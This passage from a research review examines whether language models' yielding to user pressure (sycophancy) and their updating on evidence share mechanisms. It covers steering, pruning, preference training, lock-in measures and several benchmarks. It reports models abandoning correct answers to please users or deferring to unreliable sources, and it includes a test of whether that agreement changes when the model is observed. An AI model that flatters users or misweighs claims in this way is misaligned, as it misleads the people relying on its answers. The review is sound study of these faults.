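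Ma and colleagues also calculated the average shift in a model's activations that pressure and evidence each caused. The cosine similarity of the two shifts, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.40 and 0.84. They conclude that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence rely on shared mechanisms, so suppressing one tends to suppress the other. Consistent with this, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the two behaviours also rise and fall together across models without such training.

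This evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison run had no second message, so both shifts include the effect of adding any second message, even "Please repeat your answer". The ranking also doesn't distinguish components that push towards the right answer from those that push towards the wrong one. Components that pass information from any text to the answer would rank highly in both lists, even if the model processed pressure and evidence separately.

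Ma and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off is easier to avoid where the overlap is smaller, but their results don't fit this well. Gemma had the largest overlap among the top 50 neurons on every question set, yet combined training achieved its aim on all four. Qwen3 had the smallest overlap on three of the four sets and was the hardest model to improve.

If the two directions partly coincide, removing the shared part might allow researchers to control each behaviour separately. Ma and colleagues tried this without retraining, by adding a direction to the activations while the model scored its answers. From the yielding direction v and the updating direction u they computed

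v′ = v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u,

which is the part of v at right angles to u, and they adjusted u in the same way. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and both updating rates did. The adjustment raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

The gains were modest. In the best adjusted setting for Llama-3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. The test used the 120 TruthfulQA questions, and the 1.5-point gain comes from a single question. For Gemma, the best setting used the original directions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reports larger gains from adjusting a model's attention to the words that contain pressure or evidence. Averaged over five models, pressure following was 18.8 points lower than with the strongest alternative. When a wrong claim and contrary evidence appeared together, updating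 was 5.5 points higher.

### What the training data distinguish

A more basic explanation of the trade-off is that the training data may not contain the distinction the model is supposed to learn, between disagreement that is evidence and disagreement that is not. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tested this with invented problems in which a model reads clues of stated reliability and chooses between two answers, and a user then disagrees. Whether the disagreement counts as evidence depends only on the user's stated reliability, and its wording can stay the same.

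Yang and Yeung fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only to resist pressure. Without any intervention, the model had resisted pressure in 28% of cases and updated on good evidence in 88%. After the fine-tuning, it resisted every time, even when the pressure came in unfamiliar wording, but updated in only 1% of cases. Training for both resistance and updating could produce good results on both, but they saw signs that the model had memorised the templates.

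In *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), Yang and Yeung trained a model with DPO and varied the weight on examples that reward updating. With a weight of zero, the model never followed a reliable source, and in 85% of cases it rejected a source that was no better than chance. At the highest weight, it followed the reliable source in 97% of cases and never rejected the useless one. No weight in between taught it to distinguish the two sources. Before training, it had followed the reliable source in 67% of cases and rejected the useless one in 52%, so the training made it worse at telling them apart.

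The reason is that the preferred response depended only on whether the user simply disagreed or gave testimony, not on how reliable the source was. Changing the weight could therefore make the model more or less deferential, but not better at judging when to defer. The two studies use the same kind of problem and the same base model, so they are not independent evidence, but the argument applies to any training data where the preferred response doesn't depend on reliability. It may also explain why balanced training worked for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. Their right and wrong arguments looked alike, so the model had to use its own knowledge to choose between them.

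Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built the distinction into the reward. They gave a model two passages of evidence, C and C′, that support opposite positions, and first recorded its answers b(C) and b(C′) without any pressure. They then added an authority's opinion to the prompt and rewarded the new answer y with

1 − P(y contradicts b(C)),

using a separate classifier to estimate the probability. When the evidence was C′, the comparison was with b(C′) instead, so the model could not earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. Further terms rewarded it for taking the position that the evidence supported and penalised vague or agreeable replies.

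As in cue training, the target is the model's own answer without pressure, but this reward favors answers that stay the same under pressure and change with the evidence. After training, all seven models tested differed more in their answers to the two opposing passages, and resistance to pressure mostly improved. On a separate test with a different kind of pressure, five models became 16–17 points less likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

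The same classifier supplied both the reward and the main measurements, so some of the improvement may reflect answers that suit the classifier. Removing the reward term for following the evidence against the authority's opinion reduced the difference between Llama-3.1's answers to opposing passages from 0.42 to 0.24, close to the original model's values of 0.30 on factual questions and 0.21 on opinion questions. Resistance to pressure hardly changed, so a test of resistance alone would not have detected this drop.

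## Measurements of lock-in and resistance to updating in existing models

Unlike the training experiments, the studies in this section measured existing models without changing them. Many of these models keep answers that the evidence no longer supports. In one form of this, called reasoning lock-in, a model settles on an answer early and further reasoning or information rarely changes it. The studies show how rigid a model may already be before anyone trains it for consistency, and they suggest causes other than consistency training. They can't show that such training causes lock-in, because none of them compared a model with a version that lacked it. They also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

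### An early guess and the reasoning that follows it

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, base a theory of lock-in on this fact. In their theory, the model first draws a guess h₀ about the answer to a question q. It then writes each reasoning step Rₜ with probability

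P(Rₜ given q, h₀ and all earlier steps).

After a model draws a first guess, h₀, it is more likely to write steps that agree with h₀ than steps that contradict it, so its reasoning increasingly supports the guess. Its stated confidence rises as the text becomes more consistent, but its chance of being right was fixed when it drew h₀. To take invented numbers, suppose the first guess is right 60% of the time and longer reasoning raises average confidence from 70% to 95%. Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) then grows from 10 to 35 percentage points.

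Their data are mostly evidence against the theory. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions under four instructions, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Overconfidence fell from about 49 points with no reasoning to about 25 points with the most reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and these figures imply that average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Some errors persisted, however. The model gave the same wrong answer to a syllogism, with full confidence, both without reasoning and after brief reasoning. Accuracy was also almost the same after brief reasoning (73%) as after the longest reasoning (74%), which fits the theory better.

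Hiremath and Hiremath base their argument on a different measure, the expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average can't be smaller than the overall overconfidence, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure but not in the average. Yet the reported errors are between 0.015 and 0.104, while the reported overconfidence is between 0.25 and 0.49, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The researchers could also score only 42% of the responses. The theory remains plausible, but for these reasons the experiment gives it little support.

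A rise in a model's stated confidence would be ambiguous even with better data. Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for lock-in across many questions at once. Under the martingale property, an agent's present belief should not predict the direction in which further thought will move it. For each reasoning step, they record the belief before and after, both between 0 and 1, and fit the line

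b(after) − b(before) = β₀ + M · b(before) + error.

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance between the earlier belief and the change in belief, divided by the variance of the earlier belief. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He, Shirado and colleagues call "belief entrenchment". If M is 0.1, for example, the expected change for a belief of 0.9 is 0.08 higher than for a belief of 0.1, so the higher belief might rise by 0.04 while the lower one falls by 0.04.

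The study measured beliefs by having GPT-4o rate how strongly the reasoning favoured a claim. On a small sample, the ratings of two human judges correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. Errors in GPT-4o's ratings would tend to lower M, because rating an earlier belief too high makes the following change look too small. The true drift may therefore be somewhat larger than the scores indicate.

The study tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. It ran each model with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to favour its first view. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103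 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. These are averages per step, so the drift can build up over a long chain of reasoning. The instructions made little difference, with M averaging 0.072 under the instruction to think critically and 0.082 under the instruction to favour the first view. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from 0.

Positive scores could have a harmless cause, since a model might open with cautious wording and then state more plainly a view it already held. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because combinations with scores further from 0 also produced worse forecasts. At a score of 0, forecasts were slightly better than answering 50% every time, and at 0.04 they were worse. However, this is only a correlation across combinations, and it did not appear for paper acceptance.

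Like other martingale tests, the score does not detect a model that never changes its belief. He, Shirado and colleagues studied only how models handle their own reasoning, not how they respond to later evidence from outside. They found a drift towards the first view, which is different from refusing a correction.

### New information in the middle of reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether reasoning models use corrections they receive while reasoning. They altered mathematics and programming problems, for instance by changing a number, and gave a model the altered version. At a point between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning, they stopped the model, inserted an update that restored the original problem, and let it continue. A model that ignored the update would solve the wrong problem.

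Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the update came late. When the update came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors were what Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt", in which the model fails to validate the new information and work it into its solution. Adding a short instruction eliminated the drop on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. So on the easier problems, the models could use the update but did not do so reliably without the instruction.

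The main tests used open models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because the interfaces of commercial models don't let users interrupt the reasoning. Every update was correct and necessary, so a model that accepted any inserted text would have scored well. The tests therefore measure whether models accept correct updates, but not whether they reject incorrect or unnecessary ones.

### Conclusions whose premises change

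In conversation, new facts usually arrive after a model has already answered. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses 900 generated conversations in which a program computes the correct answer after every message. Some use default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. Suppose Kitylus normally glow and Deraw is a Kitylu. The model should conclude that Deraw glows, and withdraw this when it learns that Deraw is an exception. Other conversations use inheritance, where a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it. Because the names are made up, a model has no knowledge about them from training to rely on or to give it a reason to resist an update.

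The table shows two measures for each kind of conversation. "First answer kept" is the share of cases in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its first answer. The gap, in percentage points, is the model's accuracy when the next fact supports a "yes" it has just given, minus its accuracy when the next fact defeats that "yes".

| Model | First answer kept, default rules | First answer kept, inheritance | Gap, default rules | Gap, inheritance |
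|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 3% | 0% | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% | 55 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 34% | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3% | 2% | −1 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12% | 14% | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% | 60 | 32 |

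Rigidity depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.1 almost never revised a "yes" when an exception to a default rule was introduced, getting only 3.5% of these cases right, but it did much better on inheritance. GPT-5-mini often missed an exception when it first appeared, but rarely kept its first answer to the end. The largest contrast is within one model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer directly or reason at length first. On default rules, reasoning cut the share of outdated answers it kept from 48% to 3%.

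After each update in the default-rule conversations, the models also had to say whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20% of those cases. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that such models understand the update but fail to act on it.

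It is doubtful that Llama recognizes weakening facts. When the conclusion had already been overturned and Llama was given another negative-sounding fact, it wrongly labeled that fact as weakening 84% of the time, so it may have applied the label to anything negative. Recognition also depends on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the update before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at spotting weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%.

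Helwe and colleagues' ReviseQA benchmark adds or removes facts and rules at each turn of a conversation. Removing a premise tests whether a model drops a conclusion that has lost its support. Helwe and colleagues found that current models often failed to stay logically consistent as they updated. Harman's defence of keeping a belief whose grounds one has forgotten does not justify keeping such a conclusion, because the conversation records both the premise and its removal.

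*DeltaLogic* (2026) tests models on logic problems before and after one small edit to the premises. Qwen3-4B solved 65% before the edit and 45% after it. Its score for inertia, the tendency to keep the old answer, was 0.60. Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, did far better. A model can therefore solve the original problem and still fail to revise its answer when the premises change, and small models differ widely in how they fail.

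A model that revises its conclusions more often does not necessarily revise them better. *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie et al., 2024) tested models with a task borrowed from psychology. A reasoner is told that Anna studies in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. The reasoner can conclude that Anna is in the library. A third sentence then casts doubt on this conclusion by adding a condition, such as the library being open, or leaves it intact by mentioning another reason to study there. Models that were good at revising when they should were often worse at keeping the conclusion when nothing had undermined it.

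### A model's own earlier answer

The tests above don't separate attachment to an answer from difficulty with the new information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separates them by sometimes hiding a model's first answer from it. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50–100%, and answered again. It could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the answer was replaced with "xx".

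Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with the model, the figures were 85% and 39%. When there was no advice, seeing its own answer still made the model more confident, although it had learned nothing. Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

- The researchers replaced the model's answer to a very easy question with a wrong one. The model corrected it in 74.5% of cases, so it was not just copying the text.
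- They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt. The effect was about as strong, so it does not come from trusting the prompt over stored knowledge.
- They told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The effect disappeared, with changes in 31.3% of cases when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. The last experiment supports this explanation more than a general attachment to any answer the model is shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview also preferred answers that were shown to be their own. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues found a similar bias in tests of 19 models (*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*).

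Gemma and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to disagreement. The researchers could not check this in o1-preview, because they had no access to its probabilities. Suppose a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. Bayes' theorem gives

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56,

so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the theorem requires. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it at about 27%, and it would switch. Even advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is worthless on a question with two options, usually changed the answer unless Gemma's initial confidence was above 0.77. Supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

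The two biases partly cancel. When Gemma received opposing advice, its final confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low on average if that answer was hidden, and 9 points too high if it was visible. A model can therefore look fairly well balanced because two errors offset each other, and training that removes only one of them could make its overall behaviour worse. For instance, training it to resist criticism would leave its attachment to its own answers in place. Models are also sensitive to criticism about facts that are hardly in doubt. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used social pressure and general scepticism, but no specific evidence, to get models to abandon or suspend claims such as that the Earth is not flat.

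### Strength and direction of evidence

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) lets us compare the influence of new evidence with that of an earlier answer. The study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment, the researchers kept the model's previous estimate fixed and altered the patient's breathing measurements. The table shows the average change in Qwen3-8B's estimate, in percentage points.

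| Strength of new evidence | Worsening | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Estimates moved further when the evidence was stronger, and almost always in the right direction. Repeating old information changed them by less than one point on average. So the model was not locked in, but it responded more to evidence that the patient was getting worse than to evidence of improvement. Part of this difference could arise because an estimate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the room available. After this adjustment, moderate and strong evidence still had a larger effect when the patient was getting worse, but subtle evidence had a slightly larger effect when the patient was improving.

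The asymmetry is not necessarily a mistake, because even though the researchers matched the changes in the measurements, a deterioration may be more informative about the need for a ventilator than an improvement of the same size. The study did not compare the model's estimates with those of an ideal reasoner. If the model does underreact to improvement, it would be slow to lower its risk estimate for a recovering patient.

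In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements fixed and invented the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. Some of this influence may be reasonable, because the model had no evidence that the number was invented, and an earlier assessment might reflect information missing from the current record. If the current measurements contained everything relevant, the previous estimate should have made no difference. A warning that the previous assessment might be wrong or outdated reduced the previous estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error.

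Without any such intervention, showing Qwen3-8B its real previous estimate made its prediction worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. Average error also rose in all seven other models tested, by varying amounts. The models did not forecast well even without an earlier estimate, and Qwen3-8B ranked patients by risk only slightly better than chance either way. The controlled experiments are more informative than these error rates, though they used only Qwen3-8B.

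Imran and colleagues' 2025 study of Bayes' theorem gives a more favourable picture of larger models. The correlation between expected and observed updates ranged from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 to 0.74 in the 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Across all the models, it rose closely with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906), and it also rose with scores on four of six tests of general ability. An earlier study found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's error-based measure penalised the more confident model.

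Larger models were usually less sluggish too. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the slope of observed against expected updates rose from 0.39 in the 3-billion-parameter version to 0.48 in the 15-billion-parameter version, but the larger model still updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases. It is uncertain how far this improvement with size extends to models with further training. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that Qwen3 models gave to the true answer during games of Twenty Questions, and found that they struggled to update as they gathered information.

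### Possible causes

Autoregressive conditioning is the simplest explanation for lock-in, but it can't be the whole explanation. Each new token depends on the text already written, which fits the influence of invented estimates in the clinical study. It also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that late corrections do the most damage, since by then more of the reasoning is based on the old problem. But Qwen3-32B kept far fewer outdated answers when it reasoned at length, even though it then had more of its own text to condition on. And in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, a visible answer made the model less likely to change its answer only when the model took the visible answer to be its own.

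Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, is another possible cause. It could make a model too certain, as repeated majority votes do, and *Know When You're Wrong* did find overconfidence after reinforcement learning. However, the Martingale Scores suggest the opposite. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, using this kind of training heavily. With step-by-step reasoning, R1 scored lower than V3 in eight of nine comparisons. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways and He, Shirado and colleagues did not set out to test this cause. The Qwen3-32B result can't isolate the effect of this training either, because both of the model's modes use the same weights.

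Researchers have suggested that preference training causes opposite faults. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that it encourages lock-in because human raters like confident, coherent answers, while Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it makes models defer too readily to criticism. Both could be true if raters reward a model for keeping its answer until someone objects and then giving way. However, neither study compared models before and after preference training.

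The base models that Imran and colleagues tested had undergone neither preference training nor reinforcement learning, yet they updated their probabilities less than half as far as they should have. The researchers measured each probability in a separate run, so no model saw its own earlier answers. Unless the shortfall comes from using token probabilities to measure belief, some resistance to evidence is present before the training that people usually blame for it. An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same evidence to one model after pre-training, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning, with and without consistency training at the end.

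## Whether yielding to pressure and updating on evidence are one process

Training a model to keep its answers under pressure often makes it worse at accepting evidence, possibly because a single tendency to change answers drives both yielding and updating. Suppose a model changes its answer whenever a message's influence exceeds some threshold, and bare objections and sound documents exert the same kind of influence. Training can then reduce yielding only by raising the threshold, which also makes the model update less often on evidence. If the model instead detects whether a message contains a reason, training could weaken its response to bare objections without changing its response to documents.

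Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence could also be partly the same process. Objections and documents might affect the answer through the same components, as the overlap found by Ma and colleagues suggests, but be weighted differently. Training that damages the shared components would then impair updating, while training that corrects the weighting would not.

### The user's word and the professor's

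Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that giving in to a user is one case of a generally useful process, in which a model revises its answer based on whatever is in its prompt. If so, the model's fault is giving the user's word too much weight, not seeking approval. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They took questions that a model answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a wrong option, and varied the sentence's stated source.

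Credible sources, such as a professor or a textbook, got the models to change their answers far more often than the user did, and the user did so more often than an unnamed third party. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, models followed the more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often, in many cases by a large margin.

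The researchers also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told models either that the user would see their answers or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect either way, even though separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers.

Every claim in these tests was wrong, so a model that followed the professor always made an error. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time rather than by whether it was correct, because the model can't see the answer key. Good evidence can point to a wrong answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a question with ten options, and a professor who is right 90% of the time names a different one. If the model's and the professor's errors are both spread evenly over the other options, Bayes' theorem gives each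 of the two answers a probability of about 48%. Following a slightly more accurate professor would be reasonable, even when the professor is wrong.

### Two rates that rise and fall together

In the next comparison, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the added claim gave the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks less sycophantic largely because it changes its answers less overall.

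Neither model did well on accuracy. Since right and wrong claims were equally common, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong claims from credible sources, and Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the right ones.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the pattern across models could reflect how strongly each model holds its first answer, since a more confident model would resist any contradiction, whoever made it. They therefore also compared each model with itself, with and without measures against sycophancy. These measures were system prompts that mentioned only the user and, for two open models, a direct change to the activations. When the measures made models adopt fewer of the user's claims, the models also adopted fewer claims from credible sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones, though they may not have been equally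 large.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, using

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, about one weight in ten million. On new questions, Llama then gave in to the user in 38% of cases, down from 57%, and Qwen in 29%, down from 51%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models' general abilities stayed close to their original level.

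None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source. The table shows how far, in log-odds, a claim moved each model towards the answer stated in the claim.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
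| User names the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The proportional loss depended little on who made the claim. Llama's response to wrong answers fell by 35% when they came from the user and 40% when they came from the source, while Qwen's fell by 42% and 36%. The pruned models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they kept the general ability to use context.

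The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The weights selected overlapped with the original set by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen, compared with about 1% for a selection based on factual recall. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but many others seem to matter more for one than the other.

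This is stronger evidence than the overlap in Ma and colleagues' study, because removing the weights changed the behaviour and the comparison with factual recall rules out a simple alternative explanation. But the reliable sources only asserted an answer or cast doubt on one, without supplying a document or proof for the model to check. The experiments show that models process a professor's statement much like a user's, but not whether they process an argument the same way.

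### Room to reason

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee varied how much a model could write before answering again. The model first chose an option without reasoning. The user then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. The questions came from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Model and questions | Token limit | Accuracy before challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
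|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
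| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies did not make the models yield less. With longer replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned more of its correct MMLU answers, but it also corrected more than three times as many wrong ones as it did with shorter replies. A test with a low token limit would have missed most of this self-correction.

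Lee also tested whether the same internal signal preceded both kinds of change. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's activations just after the challenge to distinguish wrong answers the model would keep from those it would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the classifier ranked an abandoned answer above a kept one 57–69% of the time (chance is 50%) and improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone. With 1,024 tokens, it no longer improved on those predictions. The activations came from before the reply, so the difference must come from what the model did while writing.

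Lee also tried to change the behaviour directly and got a similar result for answers without reasoning. Adding a "keep the answer" direction to Qwen3-4B's activations cut abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee did not repeat this with 1,024-token replies, so it is unknown whether the direction would be more selective there.

Lee withdrew another measurement, a cosine similarity of 0.785 between the directions for yielding and correcting, because shuffling the labels still gave values of 0.6–0.9. This is a reason to be cautious about the similar figures in Ma and colleagues' study, although they calculated their directions differently.

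The corrections in Lee's experiment are not updates on evidence, because the challenge contained none. The models got a chance to reason only after the challenge, so some of the corrections may have come from the reasoning and would have occurred if the user had simply asked the model to work through the question. Lee did not include that comparison.

### When a challenge helps

Let a be the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The challenge changes accuracy by

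(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when

a < c/(c + k).

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, the break-even accuracy was 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6) = 76.1%. The model started below that, at 66.0%, so the challenge raised its accuracy. With short replies, the break-even accuracy was 59.4%, and the challenge lowered the model's accuracy. OLMo-2 on ARC started at 76.6%, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

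The rule is arithmetic, so it would hold for any model. It also shows how much updating a model can lose before its accuracy after challenges falls. At an initial accuracy of 66%, lowering k by one point has the same effect as raising c by 0.66 / 0.34, or about 1.9 points. At 95%, the equivalent rise in c is 19 points. Training that makes a highly accurate model less likely to change its answers can therefore raise its accuracy after challenges while removing most of its ability to correct itself. This is a bad trade-off if the remaining errors are the ones that users most need to correct.

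### The same answer with different firmness

As in the earlier example of two coins, the same probability can rest on different amounts of evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to measure how firmly nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, hold such a probability. In their terms, the content of a model's belief is its current prediction, and the belief's weight is the number of new observations that prediction is worth.

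The model read either a full record of earlier tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by m new tosses. The researchers fitted

new estimate = constant + r · (old share of heads) + s · (new share of heads),

and calculated the weight as m · r/s. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has r = 64/82 and s = 16/82, which gives a weight of 64.

The nine models were often far from this. They weighed 64 tosses as 20–53 observations when given a record and 9–151 when given a summary, and larger models came no closer to 64. Even when a record and a summary had produced the same estimate, five of the six models studied most closely gave different estimates after the same 16 more tosses. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave both forms a weight of 58–67. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also weighed both forms at close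 to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the record.

Li and colleagues propose that models work out how much evidence supports an answer each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping track of it. To support this, they changed activations to produce the answer that a record would have produced. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change lasted about as well as a natural belief.

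These results make it less plausible that models have a single, fixed reluctance to change their minds, because they weighed the same evidence differently depending on its form and the wording of the question. The results cover only beliefs formed from text in the prompt, not knowledge from training. To extend them, Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one model on examples of evidence and another directly on the resulting probability, then seeing which revises its beliefs faster. Consistency training resembles the second case when it trains a model on its own answers.

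### Whether the two main studies conflict

The results of Shapira and colleagues and of Lee are compatible. Shapira and colleagues told the models to return only the option letter, which leaves no room for written reasoning, and found that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence moved together. Lee found the same under similar conditions. In Lee's results, the two behaviours separated only when the models gave long replies, which Shapira and colleagues did not test.

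The challenges also differed, since most of Shapira and colleagues' claims about credible sources concern a named answer, while Lee's user only expressed doubt. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that models of 7–9 billion parameters process these two kinds of challenge differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the top ten early attention heads that carried a stated opinion were the same however the user worded it. Only four of these ten were also among the top ten when the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer. That challenge relied on a different set of heads, several of which seemed to suppress the model's original answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) likewise treats naming an answer as a confound in tests of sycophancy. The pruning results fit this difference for Llama, whose response to a user's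 doubt about a correct answer fell by only 11%, but not for Qwen, where it fell by 39%.

Model size adds to the uncertainty. Shapira and colleagues observed the link between the two rates in frontier models but pruned only small ones. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Lee compressed them to run on a laptop. Nobody has shown that the separation with longer replies also occurs in frontier models.

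Reasoning may also leave yielding to pressure and updating on evidence partly linked. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six older models wrong suggestions from a user or an authority. When Qwen-2.5-7B reasoned first, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell from 38% to 8% for the user's suggestions and from 84% to 21% for the authority's. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both rates rose. The two rates moved in the same direction in all six models, but since every suggestion was wrong, a fall in both could just mean that the models had checked the answer.

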